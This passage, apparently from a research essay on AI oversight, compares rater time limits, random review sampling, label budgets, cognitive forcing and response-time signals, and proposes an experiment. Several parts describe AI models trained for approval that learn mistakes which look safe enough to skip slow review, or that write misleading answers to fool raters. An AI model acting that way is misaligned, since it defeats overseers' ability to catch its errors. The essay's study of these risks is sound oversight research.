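| 25 seconds if the AI was unsure, 10 if it was confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and participants knew which it was | 61.9% | 43.8% |
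| 25 seconds, without any AI advice | 61.9% | 61.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. The longer limit helped people overrule the AI when its confidence was low, but only if they knew it was low. No group with equal time limits had that information, so the information alone might have been enough. People without AI advice did far better on the low-confidence cases. The AI was right on only about half of them, so hiding its prediction might have helped more than adding 15 seconds.

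Breast cancer screening provides much larger-scale evidence that uneven review can work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI support. The software sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). With AI support, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with no significant increase in false alarms.

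The software also advised the radiologists on what they were looking at, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing their time differently. Unlike tumours, which don't adapt to the software, an AI model trained to win approval may learn to make mistakes that look safe enough to skip the slow review.

Developers should also consider what a mistake would cost. Suppose a quick verdict on a spelling correction has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost $10. A quick verdict on deleting a database has a 2% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would cost $100,000. The expected losses are $3 and $2,000, so the deletion should get the slow review even though the rater is much surer about it.

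### Reviewing a random sample slowly

A developer who reviews only doubtful verdicts never learns how many confident ones are wrong. Breast screening programmes eventually learn of some cancers they missed, because the women develop symptoms. In the MASAI trial, cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, though *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not significant. Many of an overseer's mistakes would never show up on their own, so the developer has to look for them by giving a random sample of verdicts a long review.

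*OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems for testing AI models, had senior reviewers recheck a random 5% of the work every week. The sample covered every problem type and difficulty level, and the reviewers didn't know who had done the work. Developers could also hide the first verdict so that it doesn't influence the reviewer. They could choose the sample only after the quick verdicts are in, so that raters can't take more care over the cases they know will be rechecked.

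Small samples reveal little about rare mistakes. If n random checks find no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below

3 / n

In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked facts that an AI model had extracted from clinical trial plans. They confirmed 35 of the 40 facts extracted with the lowest confidence, and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. Finding no errors in 24 checks is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, almost the same as the 12.5% among the low-confidence facts. Showing that the rate was below 1% would have taken about 300 checks without an error, or 75 hours at 15 minutes each.

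A long review can also miss mistakes. If slow reviewers catch only half of them, the error rate estimated from the sample will be half the true rate. Random review is also a poor defence against a single disaster, because a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including the one harmful action in 10,000. Its main use is to let the developer check whether the quick verdicts, and the confidence that goes with them, are good enough to rely on.

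### Training on a few slow judgments and many fast ones

A developer can also use slow judgments to train a model that then judges other cases. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between cheap, unreliable labels and accurate ones that cost ten times as much. They trained a language model first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones. The budgets below use the price of one accurate label as the unit.

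| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels are better when the budget is very small, because it would buy too few accurate labels to train on. They add nothing when the budget is large, and a mixture is best in between. Using the accurate labels on the cases where the model's predictions were least certain raised accuracy slightly, from 77% to 79%, at a budget of 257.

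The less accurate labels came from a small AI model rather than from hurried people, who may share mistakes that a model would learn. Language models also already largely understood the tasks, so training mostly had to show the model what was wanted. A more capable model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 92% accuracy on a different test with only ten accurate examples. If this holds for oversight, developers of today's much stronger models may gain more from a few very careful judgments than from thousands of quick ones, at least on tasks the models can already do.

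In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans described a pilot with human judgments. On a fixed budget, models predicted the most careful verdicts better when trained on a mix of quick and slower judgments than when trained mostly on the quickest. Evans also warned that training an AI system to do well on easily collected signals might work at first, but that those signals would eventually diverge from slow judgments.

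Very fast labelling works well for some simple tasks. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) pushed people to label images and short texts so quickly that they were bound to make mistakes, then corrected for these by varying the order of the items and modelling people's reaction times. This was often ten times as fast as an ordinary majority vote. But as *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) explains, the method accepts missing some items in order to be right about the ones it finds. That suits someone collecting articles about housing, who can look through more articles, but not an overseer, because the items she misses could be the dangerous ones.

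### Making people think before they see advice

A developer can slow an overseer down at the moment she is most likely to accept an AI assistant's advice without thinking. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before they saw it, and some saw it only if they asked.

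| | No AI | AI with ordinary explanations | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes, but in the cases the AI got wrong, they were still right far less often than people who had no AI. It didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and people found the system more complex to use. The three versions of cognitive forcing worked about equally well.

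Making people answer before they see the AI's advice is a bigger drawback when they are short of time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people 20 minutes to solve as many logic puzzles as they could. With a timer on screen, those who saw the advice at once took 41 seconds per puzzle and followed 59% of the AI's bad advice. Those who had to answer first took 55 seconds and followed 44%. Their accuracy was similar, at 74% and 76%, but at those speeds the first group could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and the second about 22.

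Delaying the advice until people had answered seemed to help only those who tended to follow bad advice, raising their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. This comes from an exploratory analysis, but people's tendency to follow bad advice was stable over the session. A developer could therefore measure it with some deliberately wrong suggestions, then delay the advice only for raters who accept too many of them.

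Results from other settings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of AI advice on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes training in similar techniques that improved diagnosis in one trial and made no difference in another. *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which cognitive forcing made people rely on AI more. Answering first can also make people stick to a hasty answer, as Bago and colleagues found with news headlines, so it suits raters whose first answers are reasonably good.

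### What a rater's speed reveals

Raters also produce information without any extra work, because software can record how long each choice takes. In the diffusion model, a person who strongly prefers one answer accumulates evidence for it quickly. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this to estimate the strength of a preference:

strength = (share who choose A − share who choose B) / average time to choose

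The model gives the following results when its threshold and noise are both set to 1:

| Strength of preference for A | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A developer who saw only the choices could hardly distinguish a preference strength of 2 from one of 4, because people choose A almost every time in both cases. But they choose about twice as fast when the preference is twice as strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise concludes that response times add information to choices when preferences are strong.

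So far, response times have been much more useful in simulations than with real raters. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked each rater's choices by speed and trained a reward model to match both the choices and the ranking. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary training. When 227 crowd workers compared AI answers, their response times didn't help. The workers had to explain and categorise their choices, which may have hidden the link between speed and strength of preference. Agreement between raters was a better guide to that strength, and improved the reward model's score on a separate test by three percentage points.

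A rater's speed is misleading whenever it depends on something other than the strength of her preference. Long answers take longer to read, some people are slower than others, and a rater may answer the phone halfway through. Comparing each rater only with herself, on texts of similar length, removes some of these differences. But this comparison still can't distinguish a rater who is sure from one who clicked without reading, so both would count as having strong preferences. A model trained to sound right could also get very fast approvals for wrong answers, and a developer who gave extra weight to speed would then reward those answers even more.

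### An experiment on oversight itself

Most of these choices depend on how accurately people judge AI systems' answers after a minute, an hour or an afternoon, which nobody has measured. Researchers could measure it with a few hundred AI answers that specialists have already checked at length. Each question would have an honest answer and a misleading one, written by an AI model to win approval for a false conclusion. The researchers would then randomly assign each rater a limit of one minute, five minutes, 15 minutes, one hour or four hours for each answer.

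Evans's pilot is a useful model for the new study. People's accuracy on estimation questions rose from 59% at five seconds to 79% at 320 seconds. Their accuracy on political claims rose from 56% at 20 seconds to 65% at nine minutes, but their average squared error on those claims also rose, because their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. The study should therefore record confidence after every verdict.

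In the pilot, people gave a quick answer before each slow one. In the new study, each rater should judge a question only once, so that no earlier answer influences her, and different raters should judge it at each time limit. Having several raters per limit would also show how often they make the same mistakes, which a developer needs to know to choose between one long judgment and five short ones.

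People don't always use the time they have. Rastogi and colleagues didn't let participants move on until the time was up, but only 15 of the 47 said they had often used all of it. Researchers should log what raters do, such as which sources they open, but compare raters by their assigned time limit. Comparing them by the time they took would again make slow judgments look worse than they are, because people take longer on hard questions.

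To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 74% to 84%, researchers need about 260 verdicts at each time limit, or about 520 to test honest and misleading answers separately. Collecting 520 verdicts at each of five limits would take about 2,800 hours of judging, three-quarters of it at the four-hour limit. Researchers would need more verdicts if those from the same rater or on the same question tend to agree.

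Honest and misleading answers could produce very different curves. If raters accept most misleading answers after five minutes but reject most of them after an hour, a developer should pay for the hour, because a majority vote of five-minute raters would be wrong even more often than a single five-minute rater. If raters still accept most misleading answers after four hours, the developer should instead spend the money on better evidence or more knowledgeable raters. Researchers could later train the misleading model against the verdicts from each time limit and test it on new raters, since a model that has learned what five-minute raters overlook may be much harder to catch in five minutes.
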